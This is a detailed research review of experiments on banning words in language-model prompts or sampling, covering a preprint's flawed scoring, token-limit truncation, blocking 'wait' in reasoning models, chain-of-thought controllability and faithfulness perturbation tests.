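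The preprint's significance tests add little support. It compared every pair of conditions on every task, 70 comparisons in all, and lists 14 as surviving a correction for multiple testing. Ten of these set an instruction against the control and four set a ban against the elaborated prompt. None sets one ban against another. (The list seems to come from an earlier version of the data, as it gives the filler-word ban a gain of 10.5 points on causal reasoning where the task table implies 8.6.)

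The picture changes again when the models are separated.

| Model | Control | E-Prime | Elaborated prompt | No-Have | Filler-word ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.0% | 93.7% | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 64.4% | 50.9% | 73.1% | 83.1% |
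| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 83.3% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 79.3% | 86.9% | 80.5% | 82.7% |

GPT-4o-mini did worse under all three bans than with no constraint, GPT-4o lost 5.6 points under E-Prime, and Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worse with the elaborated prompt. Jehu-Appiah nevertheless tells practitioners that all six models do better with a constraint than without one. In the preprint's own figures, E-Prime ranked last among the four interventions in two of the six models, both from OpenAI, and the elaborated prompt ranked last in three, but Jehu-Appiah claims that E-Prime ranked last in four.

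Nearly all of the overall gain comes from Sonnet and the two Gemini models. For Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together, scores rose 0.9 points with the filler-word ban and 0.5 with the elaborated prompt, didn't change with No-Have, and fell 2.7 with E-Prime. Someone who tested only these three models would have concluded that banning words doesn't help.

### The two experiments side by side

E-Prime and No-Have appear in both experiments, so the second is also a partial repeat of the first. These are the changes from the control, in percentage points:

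| Task | E-Prime, first | E-Prime, second | No-Have, first | No-Have, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical dilemmas | +15.5 | +13.4 | +19.1 | +18.2 |
| Classification | +3.1 | +4.7 | +6.5 | +6.6 |
| Epistemic calibration | −5.7 | +9.8 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Causal reasoning | +14.1 | +4.7 | +4.9 | +4.7 |
| Maths word problems | +0.4 | −0.6 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Analogical reasoning | −3.0 | −6.5 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
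| Syllogisms | −3.4 | −1.4 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

The No-Have results repeat closely, with no task moving by much more than two points. This offers limited reassurance because the two experiments share an author, three models and a similar scoring program, so the same fault could affect both.

E-Prime's effect on epistemic calibration went from a loss of 5.7 points in the first experiment to a gain of 9.8 in the second, and its advantage on causal reasoning shrank by two-thirds. One reason could be that the second analysis excludes answers that broke the rule, while the first experiment's main figures include them. But Jehu-Appiah found a loss of 1.7 points on epistemic calibration in the first experiment even among answers that obeyed E-Prime, so the exclusion explains only some of the reversal. The rest may come from the three added models or from chance.

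The first preprint's most direct argument that vocabulary bans are something other than prompting was the 13.1-point gap between the two bans on epistemic calibration. But in the second experiment, both bans raised accuracy on that task, and their scores were 2.1 points apart. They also scored identically on causal reasoning, where E-Prime had previously done far better.

The correlation of −0.75 between Haiku and GPT-4o-mini shrank to −0.098. Across all 15 pairs of models, the correlations ranged from −0.856 to +0.539 and averaged almost exactly zero. Jehu-Appiah had expected high correlations between models to recur and counts this as a failed prediction. The prediction was odd, because the most prominent correlation in the first experiment was negative and served as evidence that models differ. Correlations scattered around zero could equally mean that each model reacts to E-Prime in its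 own way or that the results are noise, and seven tasks per pair are too few to tell which.

### The regularizer account

In machine learning, regularization means restricting a model during training so that it doesn't fit its examples too closely. Jehu-Appiah uses the term for restrictions on what a model writes. On this account, training on huge amounts of fluent text gives a model strong habits of phrasing that help fluency more than accuracy. A ban interrupts these habits and makes the model monitor its output for banned words, much as some difficulties help human students learn. Having to rewrite sentences is a drawback, and a bigger one when the banned word is "to be" than when it is "very", because "very important" can simply become "critical" while "X is Y" often needs a new sentence. The best ban would therefore require a lot of monitoring and little rewriting.

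Jehu-Appiah came up with this explanation after seeing the results and calls it a hypothesis. It fits the order of the three bans, but it depends on how much watching helps and how much rewriting hurts, and the experiment measured neither. With both unknown, the explanation could have fitted almost any order.

The account also seems wrong to assume that filler words occur more often than forms of "to be". The preprint describes those forms as common but not ubiquitous in reasoning text, but in the first preprint, Jehu-Appiah had said that models kept breaking the E-Prime rule because "to be" pervades English. In the second experiment, they broke it again at the first attempt in 45.6% of trials, whereas even the model with the lowest compliance followed the filler-word ban almost 80% of the time. A model surely has more to monitor under E-Prime. The account can still attribute E-Prime's smaller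 gain to the burden of rewriting, but that burden would then have to explain the difference by itself.

The preprint proposes measuring how much monitoring each ban requires by counting the banned words in ordinary answers. It proposes estimating the amount of rewriting by comparing the wording of answers with and without the ban. The second measure would need a baseline, because two ordinary answers to the same question also differ in wording, at least when the model generates with some randomness.

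Jehu-Appiah lists four predictions for future experiments:

1. Bans should help more on tasks that a model finds difficult.
2. Two bans together should help by less than the sum of their separate gains.
3. Bans should help less where fluent answers tend to be right anyway, as in factual recall or translation.
4. Banning common, empty words should help more than banning rare or meaningful ones, if the lists are equally long.

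According to the preprint, a failure of the first or third prediction would undermine the regularizer account. The existing data already fit the first poorly. Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini scored almost the same under the control instruction, 83.9% and 84.0%, so the questions were about equally hard for them. Yet every ban raised Sonnet's score by more than 10 points and lowered GPT-4o-mini's. Among tasks, classification started at 91.5% and gained 7.6 points under the filler-word ban, while analogical reasoning started 12 points lower and gained less than one point. Jehu-Appiah suggests that differences in how companies train their models could explain why the models responded differently, and accepts that the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the regularizer account.

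The second prediction wouldn't distinguish well between explanations, because any two helpful changes tend to produce a smaller gain together than the sum of their separate gains once scores approach 100%. The fourth is the most useful test, since a scoring fault or a general benefit from longer instructions wouldn't obviously favour common, empty words over rare ones.

To see whether the reasoning itself had changed, Jehu-Appiah also used pattern-matching software to code 75 of Sonnet's answers to ethical dilemmas, 15 for each instruction. One of the features coded was explicit criticism of at least one option before the conclusion. This appeared in 6 of the 15 ordinary answers, 9 under the filler-word ban, 11 under No-Have, 12 under E-Prime and 13 with the elaborated prompt. The ordinary answers also used more bullets, numbering and bold headings, averaging 23.8 such marks per answer against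 9.3 to 12.6 under the other instructions.

Jehu-Appiah takes this as exploratory evidence that bans alter the reasoning process and push the model towards more effortful argument. But the filler-word ban and the control differ by three answers, and the software correctly identified criticism only about 80% of the time. Against that reading, ordinary answers drew on more ethical frameworks, with an average of 2.2 compared with 1.3 to 1.7 under the other instructions. They also explained causal mechanisms slightly more often than answers under any of the bans, although the restructuring hypothesis had implied more such explanations under E-Prime. Most importantly, the coding describes text, so it can't show whether the criticism led the model to its choice.

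### Could the scoring have produced the gain?

Another possibility is that the scoring program misread some of Sonnet's correct answers because of their formatting. This is an inference from the preprint's tables and scoring rules, and confirming it would require checking the answers themselves.

For multiple-choice questions, the program first looks for a tick beside a bold option, then for an answer heading, then for an explicit phrase such as "the best answer is B", then for a letter in a mathematical box. If it finds none of these, it takes the last letter in bold. If an answer discusses the options under bold headings from A to D and then concludes that the second course best respects the patient's wishes, the program would record D instead of B. An answer in continuous prose has fewer bold letters that could cause this error.

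Sonnet's scores are at least consistent with this. Under the control instruction, where its ethics answers were full of formatting, it scored 83.9%, nine points below Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. Under each of the other instructions it scored at least 94%, and the gap to Haiku closed or reversed. The control prompt in the appendix includes a request for thoroughness, which may have encouraged long, formatted answers. But the formatting counts cover only Sonnet's ethics answers, and a real improvement in reasoning would produce the same scores.

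Scoring had already interfered in the first experiment, where Jehu-Appiah found that the original program failed to read 452 of 4,429 answers. A revised version reduced this to 85. Unreadable answers can be counted, but an answer that the program reads as the wrong letter looks the same as a mistake by the model. An afternoon would be enough to settle whether this happened with Sonnet, either by reading a sample of its wrong answers or by rerunning the experiment with an instruction to end every answer in a fixed form.

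Models that broke the E-Prime rule had to try again, but the main analysis counts only first attempts, so it leaves out 1,231 of 2,700 scoreable E-Prime answers, including 399 of 502 from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The remaining answers are likely to include a larger share of easy questions, as with the compliant trials in the first experiment. The E-Prime figure under "all trials" is the same 86.7% as in the main analysis, so it also excludes the retried answers, although the preprint presents the "all trials" figures as free of this selection.

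Adding the second attempts back gives E-Prime a score of 86.3%, so the overall result hardly changes. The effect is larger for GPT-4o-mini, whose E-Prime score rises from 79.3% to 83.1%. That is within a point of its control score, so most of its apparent loss came from leaving out the second attempts. The comparison is still not clean, because the second attempts followed specific feedback and only the E-Prime prompt warned models from the start that violations would be sent back.

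### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the token limit

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the strangest results. It scored 58.8% under the control instruction, 15 points below the smaller Gemini Flash Lite and 25 below GPT-4o-mini, on questions that were fairly easy for most of the other models. Only 182 of its 520 planned control trials produced a score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, and most of its reasoning is hidden from the user. According to Oracle's documentation page *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro*, customers who use the model through Oracle can't turn the reasoning off. The experiment limited every response to 2,048 tokens. If hidden reasoning counts towards this limit, the model could reach it before writing an answer.

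Reports on Google's developer forum indicate that hidden reasoning can use up the token limit and leave a reply empty or cut short. *Regression bug in 2.5 family* describes a request with a 100-token limit that returned an empty reply and a notice that the limit had been reached. In *Gemini 2.5 API bug*, JensRoland found that with a slightly higher limit, the reply broke off after a few tokens. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, NeonByteNomad posted a log showing that the model had spent 65,535 tokens on hidden reasoning, and a support reply recommended a lower thinking budget to prevent reasoning from using all the tokens. Google's documentation gives a maximum thinking budget of 32,768 tokens, according to Superabundant in *Did the Gemini 2.5 Pro max thinking budget change?* That is 16 times the limit in the experiment.

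Jehu-Appiah noticed that Gemini gave replies of 1 to 50 words under E-Prime, and treated them as a real effect of the ban. But Gemini also lost 65% of its trials under the control instruction, which had no ban. The preprint attributes the drop from 15,600 planned trials to 14,482 to the removal of duplicates. That can't fully explain the drop, because removing duplicates still leaves one copy of each distinct trial. According to the appendix, the analysis also excluded failed requests and empty replies. Many of the missing trials were probably Gemini's.

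A truncated reply can lower the score more than an empty one, because if it stops in the middle of discussing option A, the program may well find a letter and mark the answer wrong. An instruction that leads the model to think or write less would leave more replies intact and so raise the score without improving the reasoning. The counts fit this explanation fairly well. The elaborated prompt, which makes answers longest, yielded 116 usable trials and 50.9% accuracy. The control yielded 182 trials and 58.8%, and E-Prime yielded 197 (counting second attempts) and 64.4% on first attempts. No-Have and the filler-word ban had the most usable trials, 249 and 243, and the highest accuracy, 73.1% and 83.1%.

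Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gains over the control are 4.1 points for E-Prime, 4.2 for the elaborated prompt, 5.3 for No-Have and 5.6 for the filler-word ban. The gap between the best and worst interventions shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.5, and the standard error of the smaller gap is at least 1.1. So all four interventions still beat the control without this model, but the results give much weaker support to the claim in the preprint's title that trivial bans help more than deep ones.

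Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a poor test of whether changing a model's words changes its reasoning. The software checked the visible reply for banned words. If the model did most of its reasoning in hidden text, it may have used "to be" throughout that reasoning and avoided the verb only in the reply.

### What the filler words refute

No independent replication of either experiment appears to have been published as of October 2026. That calls for caution, because gains from clever prompts have a poor record of replication. *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Language Model Reasoning Lack Replicability* retested several techniques claimed to improve reasoning, on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and found that the gains generally did not replicate.

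The mechanism proposed in the first preprint is very doubtful, whichever explanation of the gain is right. The preprint attributed better ethical reasoning to the loss of sentences like "this is wrong" and "the patient has a right". Banning "very" and "just" leaves those sentences available, yet ethical accuracy still rose by 15 points, slightly more than under E-Prime. If the gain is real, it doesn't require removing "to be" or "to have". If it comes from formatting or truncated replies, reasoning didn't improve. Banning "to be" could still have a small effect of its own on top of the shared gain, but the best candidate for one is a harmful effect on analogical reasoning. Accuracy there fell by 6.5 points under E-Prime and didn't fall under the filler-word ban, though the drop isn't statistically significant after correcting for repeated questions.

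Jehu-Appiah also withdraws the claim that choosing a model's language is a separate kind of engineering, and now classes vocabulary bans as a prompting technique. The preprint keeps the weaker claim that bans make a model reason better, but lacks evidence for it, because nobody has swapped the texts to test whether the writing produced under a ban caused the gain. The models in both experiments also received every ban as an instruction, so they had an extra task as well as a smaller vocabulary. Blocking the words during generation, without telling the model, would shrink the vocabulary but not add the task.

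## Words discouraged by instruction and words blocked during generation

On each pass, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate program called a sampler draws one of them. There are therefore two places to remove a word. An instruction goes into the prompt, which the model takes in again on every pass, so it can alter the computation from the first token onwards, even in sentences that would never have contained the word. A block works on the sampler. It sets the probability of the banned word to zero and scales up the rest so that they again add up to one:

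p′(w) = p(w) / (1 − p(banned))

Suppose a model has written "Smoking" and gives "is" a probability of 0.6, "causes" 0.3 and "remains" 0.1. Blocking "is" raises "causes" to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and "remains" to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

Blocking a word during generation gives the same probabilities as sampling as usual and drawing again whenever the banned word comes up. The text is therefore unchanged until the model is about to write a banned word. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) state the equivalent rule for generation without randomness in *CRANE*: imposing a constraint doesn't change ordinary output that already satisfies it.

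A block also works one token at a time, which can lead a model into awkward sentences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model opens a sentence with "The cause" 70% of the time and "The drug" 30% of the time, and that it avoids "to be" in 10% of the sentences that begin "The cause" and 80% of those that begin "The drug". Without a block, 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%, of the sentences that avoid the verb begin with "The drug". Under a block, only 30% do, because the block doesn't change how the model opens the sentence. In the other 70%, the model usually has to complete a sentence without the "is" it would normally use. Telling the model about the ban can help it choose an opening that makes the verb easier to avoid.

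### What a silent block would test

Jehu-Appiah's instructions removed a word (when the model followed them), made the model monitor its wording, and suggested how to rephrase. Blocking the word during generation, without telling the model, only removes the word. In the invented test from earlier, a ban raised accuracy from 80% to 86%. If a block also raised it to 86%, that would show that removing the word was enough. If accuracy stayed at 80%, the gain probably depended on something else in the instruction.

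Comparing a silent block with the same block plus the instruction would be cleaner still. Neither set of answers would contain the word, so researchers would not have to discard answers that broke the rule, as Jehu-Appiah did with almost half of the E-Prime trials. The comparison would also separate the two parts of the regularizer account, because a silent block interrupts habitual phrasing without requiring any monitoring.

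Jehu-Appiah's two experiments used only instructions. The closest blocking experiments targeted different words, those that reasoning models write when they go back over their work.

### Blocking "wait"

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) collected 17 words that one reasoning model used often, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "check", "again" and "any". Their method, NoWait, blocked these words in the open models QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B. They tested the models mainly on American school mathematics competitions, AMC 2023 and the harder AIME of 2024 and 2025.

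In all nine comparisons, the reasoning became 13 to 31% shorter. Accuracy rose in five and fell in four, with changes between −2.7 and +6.0 points. It fell much further when Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer without its usual thinking, dropping from 66.7% to 20.0% on AIME 2025. The model seemed to need to write out its reasoning, though it could do so without these particular words.

Later results are less favourable. *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen3-32B and also tried a prompt that asked for the shortest route to an answer, without repeated working or second checks. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, with changes in reasoning length in brackets.

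| Test | Block, Wang and colleagues | Block, Luo and Chen | Prompt, Luo and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 2023 | −0.8 (−13%) | −2.5 (−24%) | −0.8 (−31%) |
| AIME 2024 | +2.0 (−16%) | −3.3 (−21%) | +2.2 (−30%) |
| AIME 2025 | −2.7 (−14%) | −14.4 (−23%) | +3.3 (−28%) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | −6.1 (−15%) | −0.3 (−21%) | −1.0 (−40%) |

Each AIME has only 30 problems, and Luo and Chen ran each problem three times, so 14.4 points is 13 answers out of 90. That is still more than they would expect from chance. They also cite a separate repeat by the developers of another method, ThinkBrake, in which blocking the words lowered the score by 9 points on AIME 2024 and 12 on AIME 2025. Both groups are promoting rivals to NoWait, so they have some interest in making it look weak. But their results agree, and Luo and Chen found an average loss of only 2.7 points over seven tests, which suggests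 they weren't trying to discredit it.

The teams may disagree partly because they blocked different tokens. Wang and colleagues began with every token that contained one of their words, then removed unreasonable matches by hand and didn't publish the final list. Luo and Chen found that the first step matches 918 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, including "know" (which contains "now"), "company" ("any") and "button" ("but"). They blocked only 89 tokens, all of which stood for the words themselves. Blocking forms of "to be" would raise the same difficulty, since "this" and "disease" both contain "is".

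The comparison with the prompt is the closest one here between instructing a model to avoid words and blocking them. The prompt shortened the reasoning more than the block did on all four tests in the table, and on AIME 2025 it did so without the block's 14-point loss. But the prompt forbade an activity, while the block removed words, some of which are common in ordinary mathematics. A model can't easily write "for any integer n" or "another root" without "any" and "another", so the loss might come from blocking those words and have little to do with "wait".

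Blocking words can also raise accuracy without improving the reasoning, because shorter runs are less likely to hit the length limit. Both teams counted a run as wrong if it hit the limit before finishing, which happened to 13% of Luo and Chen's ordinary runs on AIME 2025. The token limit may have distorted Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores in Jehu-Appiah's second experiment in a similar way. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalized "wait", "hmm", "but" and similar words in a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, stayed about level and replies became about 1,000 tokens shorter, but the share of failures they attributed to excessive reflection and cut-off replies fell from 86% to 37%. If fewer runs were cut off but accuracy stayed level, the penalty may have caused new mistakes.

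Wang and colleagues thought that the type of training decides whether a model can do without these words. Three smaller Qwen3 models, trained by distillation (on reasoning that a stronger model wrote), lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-32B, trained by reinforcement learning (which rewards correct answers), lost under 3. This explanation now looks doubtful, because Luo and Chen measured a 14-point loss on Qwen3-32B itself, and the distilled models were also smaller. Ding and colleagues' model was distilled too, but still performed well on MATH500 without the words. The difficulty of the problems may matter as much as the training.

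*Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) reports a directly contrary result and includes a control that most of these studies lack. It identified tokens at which a model's internal state carries unusually high information about the correct answer, and found that "wait"-like words were common among them. Setting their probability to zero clearly lowered accuracy in mathematics, while blocking other tokens made little or no difference, so the loss depends on which words are blocked.

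### Whether re-checking goes too

Blocking "wait" would change a model's reasoning if the model stopped checking its work, but mostly its wording if it went on checking in other words. Wang and colleagues compared two solutions by Qwen3-32B to the same AMC problem. In the ordinary solution, the model derived essentially the same algebra five times. With the 17 words blocked, it still discarded a false root and checked the answer in both original equations. This is a single example, but it shows that a model can re-check its work without any of those words.

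Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, restarted a model several times from points where it had begun to reflect. In one case, it wrote "Wait, let me double-check" on the first attempt and "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake" on another. At other points, it reflected on some attempts and continued with the solution on others. These optional reflections mostly confirmed what the model had already written, and "wait" tended to have a lower probability at those points.

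They therefore blocked "wait" only where its probability was low. Across five models, the reasoning became 8.4 to 18.7% shorter at nearly the same accuracy. The rescaling formula helps explain why this is gentler. Blocking a word with a probability of 0.2 multiplies the probability of every other token by 1.25. But in the replies where Ding and colleagues' model wrote "wait" most often, the word had an average probability of 0.88. Blocking it at that probability multiplies the other tokens' probabilities by 8.3 and forces a continuation that the model would have chosen only 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues report that other likely words can still introduce a reflection when one is needed.

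A study that counts words would miss these substitutes. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) detects self-reflection by searching for keywords, and "wait" accounts for about 97% of the reflections it found in one model's output. With "wait" blocked, the same search would find almost no reflection, even if the model were still reflecting.

A model can also check its work less while words like "wait" remain as frequent in its reasoning. Luo and Chen's own method, DoubtLess, shifts the probabilities of the large model's next token instead of banning words. The shift comes from the difference between a much smaller model's predictions when it reads the reasoning so far under two prompts, one asking for brevity and one for thoroughness. With this method, Qwen3-32B wrote 31% less reasoning with about the same accuracy. Most of the cut came after the correct answer had first appeared, where the model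 had been repeating checks. Yet "wait", "but" and "alternatively" were at least as frequent per thousand tokens as before.

Luo and Chen included an active control in which they kept the sizes of the shifts but assigned them to randomly chosen tokens. The length of the reasoning changed by only 1%, so disturbing the model's habitual choices at random was not enough to shorten its reasoning. This result does not directly test the regularizer account, which is about accuracy rather than length.

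The effect of losing a check depends on when it would have come. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it falls before or after the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word tends to open a reconsideration or a new line of thought, while after it the model is usually double-checking or restating a solution it already has. In correct runs of Qwen3-32B, Luo and Chen found that 32 to 69% of the reasoning came after the correct answer first appeared, depending on the test. A block could remove much of this checking without harm, but not all of it. In one AIME problem, a late check restored a root that the model had wrongly thrown out.

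Models can also learn to solve such problems without writing "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning on models that already hardly ever wrote the word. Median accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 42.9 points, and in 17 of the 18 cases the models still almost never wrote "wait". One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% while writing it four times in 2.4 million tokens, though its low starting score was partly due to the prompt format. No other opener on their list, such as "hmm" or "hold on", replaced it. Models usually learn the word from training data. When developers trained 14 models on reasoning text, 13 began writing it.

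Kou and colleagues also trained a small model on 512 solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", then applied reinforcement learning. The model's use of the word fell from 7.5 times per thousand tokens to zero, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. This is strong evidence that good mathematical reasoning doesn't require "wait". It is weaker evidence about re-checking, because they measured words and point out that a model can reflect without using them.

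In a model that habitually writes "wait", the word is part of the reasoning process, even if another word could do the same job, because it appears more often after errors and changes what the model writes next. Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into a partial solution and let the model continue. After reinforcement learning, a model that had already used "wait" wrote it within two sentences in 74% of cases with an error and 25% of cases without one. Ding and colleagues found that inserting a single "wait" made further ones about 100 times more probable over the next 20 tokens.

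*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) targeted hesitation at its source by switching off internal features linked to it. "Wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per thousand tokens, and replies shrank from about 7,800 tokens to 3,500, while accuracy held up on three of four tests. Replies shortened much more than they did with NoWait on mathematics, though the models were different. The difference would make sense if blocking a word leaves much of the tendency to reconsider in place.

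The carrier view fits most of the evidence on "wait", because models need to write out their steps but can usually do so without this word. The losses on AIME 2025 are the main reason for caution. Unlike a model that learned without "wait", one that loses the word halfway through a hard problem may not find another way to proceed in time.

### Forced formats

Programmers use the same masking to make a model produce a valid computer query or a bare formula. At each step the sampler allows only tokens that could still lead to valid output. This restricts the model far more than a vocabulary ban does. According to Banerjee and colleagues, Tam and colleagues found that such restrictions can lower accuracy.

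*CRANE* offers a proof of how this can happen. Suppose a model must decide whether any route leads from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single pass through its layers. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited class of computations in one pass, called TC⁰, and most computer scientists believe the route problem lies outside this class. If the model can write freely first, it can record its progress token by token. Given enough tokens, a suitably built model could then carry out any step-by-step procedure.

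The remedy is to allow free reasoning and enforce the format only on the answer. Banerjee and colleagues report gains of up to 10 points over the alternatives on tests of symbolic mathematics and logic. Some of the gain over unconstrained output may come from repairing formulas rather than from better reasoning, since in their opening example the model that reasons freely without a format produces a formula with a syntax error. The proof concerns problems of growing size and doesn't predict how much a particular model will lose on questions of ordinary length.

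The loss in this proof occurs because the format leaves no room for working. A ban on "to be" leaves plenty of room, and in principle a model could record the same working with a much smaller vocabulary, since any text can be written in a code with two symbols. The harm done by strict formats is therefore not evidence that missing words damage reasoning. A ban may still hurt real models in practice, because they learned to reason in ordinary prose and can't simply switch codes.

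### Whether an instruction reaches the reasoning

Blocking a word during generation works wherever the programmer turns the block on, and Luo and Chen applied theirs to both the reasoning and the reply. An instruction works only if the model follows it, and models follow instructions poorly in their chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues (2026) gave models problems and a rule about how to reason. When the rule was, for example, to work through a genetics question without the word "chromosome", Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time.

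OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks in science, general knowledge and programming, with rules for the chain of thought such as avoiding keywords, writing only in lower case or adding a given word to every sentence. Compliance in the chain of thought ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the models. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it, so they hadn't misunderstood it.

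Across the whole set of rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7% of the time in its chain of thought and 61.9% of the time in its final replies. Larger models complied somewhat more often in their reasoning, although the benefit tapered off. Longer reasoning, harder problems and more reinforcement learning were all associated with lower compliance. In one open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during training.

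Length may explain some of this. A chain of thought fails if the forbidden word appears even once, and it is often much longer than the reply. If each sentence independently has a 1% chance of containing the word, a model will get through 20 sentences without using it 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), but through 300 sentences only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A model can therefore avoid the word in 99% of its sentences and still have a compliance rate of 5%. Measuring how far a ban altered the reasoning would require the number of banned words per thousand words, with and without the instruction.

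Length probably isn't the whole explanation. Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the same OLMo model raised its use of "wait" from about 5 to 12.7 per thousand tokens. The training strengthened at least one habit of phrasing while the model became worse at changing its phrasing on request. This is consistent with the regularizer account, but the evidence comes from one model, and the two findings may have separate causes.

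*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about instructions in general. Models trained for long reasoning often followed instructions less well, especially as their output grew longer. Simple interventions made them follow instructions somewhat better but reason worse. If the same holds for instructions about vocabulary, a ban that actually affected a model's reasoning could make that reasoning worse in a way that a ban obeyed only in the reply would not.

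"Chromosome" is also harder to avoid in genetics than "very" is in any subject, so these rates don't carry over directly to the filler-word ban. But they do undermine the usual check on whether a ban worked, which is to have software search the reply for banned words. That search covers the reasoning only if the model does its working in the visible reply. If a reasoning model does most of its working beforehand, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in Jehu-Appiah's second experiment, a reply without banned words shows only that the model can rephrase its conclusions.

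## Reasoning text paraphrased, shortened, corrupted or replaced by dots

An experimenter who edits a model's reasoning directly doesn't have to rely on the model to follow instructions. The model writes its working, the experimenter alters it, and the model answers from the altered version. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four such edits, or perturbation tests, and researchers still use versions of all four:

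- Early answering: cut the reasoning off partway and have the model answer at once.
- Inserted mistakes: put an error into one step, then let the model continue from there.
- Paraphrase: have another model reword the text without changing its meaning. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning and let the original model finish, because the last steps usually state the answer.
- Filler tokens: replace the whole text with dots.

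To measure the effect, let z be the probability that the model gives its original answer after reading its own reasoning, and z′ the probability of the same answer after the edit. Resck and colleagues use three measures:

Drop in probability = z − z′

Drop in log-probability = log z − log z′

Change of answer = 1 if a different option is now the most probable, otherwise 0

In the earlier question about pens, three cost 2 dollars and the model has to find the price of twelve. The options are 6, 8, 9 and 12 dollars. The model writes, "Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs 2 dollars. The price is 8 dollars," and gives 8 dollars a probability of 0.90. The probabilities in this example are invented.

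| Edit | What the model reads before answering | Probability of 8 dollars | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | New answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | "Twelve pens make four groups of three." | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.22 | No |
| Inserted mistake | "Twelve pens make six groups of three," plus the model's own continuation | 0.15 | 0.75 | 1.79 | Yes, 12 dollars |
| Paraphrase | "A dozen pens is four lots of three, at 2 dollars a lot," plus the model's own continuation | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.02 | No |
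| Filler tokens | A row of dots | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 | No |

The dots halve the probability of 8 dollars, but the answer stays the same as long as no other option rises above 0.45. A study that recorded only changes of answer would miss this effect. The other two measures, the drops in probability and log-probability, differ mainly when the model was initially unsure. Falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and from 0.30 to 0.10 are both drops of 0.20 in probability, but the drops in log-probability are 0.25 and 1.10. Resck and colleagues mostly use the logarithm because the plain drop cannot exceed z. The choice made little difference in their data, where every pair of measures had a correlation of at least 0.67.

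### What the tests can distinguish

On the report view, the model reaches its answer outside the text, so none of the four edits should matter much. On the carrier view, inserting a mistake should change the answer, but paraphrasing shouldn't. On the identity view, paraphrasing should matter too, at least if it replaces words that are part of the reasoning. The invented figures fit the carrier view.

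Real results are harder to interpret. If adding a mistake to the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and corrected the error. If cutting the reasoning short doesn't change the answer, the model may have settled on it in advance, or the missing steps may have been easy enough to do in a single pass. Lanham and colleagues also warn that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that other reasoning can be unfaithful.

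Researchers use the filler test for two purposes. Lanham and colleagues asked whether a model is more accurate with dots than with no reasoning text, which would suggest that it computes something useful while reading them. Zaman and Srivastava ask whether replacing the full reasoning with dots changes the model's answer, which measures how much the model relies on that reasoning. A model can benefit from dots and still rely on its written reasoning. If the model in the example gave 8 dollars a probability of 0.30 with no text, then the dots would raise it to 0.45 and the written steps to 0.90.

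Zaman and Srivastava recommend replacing the reasoning text with a single "..." instead of a long row of them when measuring how much a model relies on that text, because filler that doesn't repeat gives more reliable measurements. A single "..." also leaves the model little room for hidden computation, which matters for newer models.

### The results from 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, averaging only four sentences each. The reliance scores in the table are roughly the chance that an edit changes the answer, averaged over the edit's possible positions in the text.

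| Questions | Reliance, early answering | Reliance, mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

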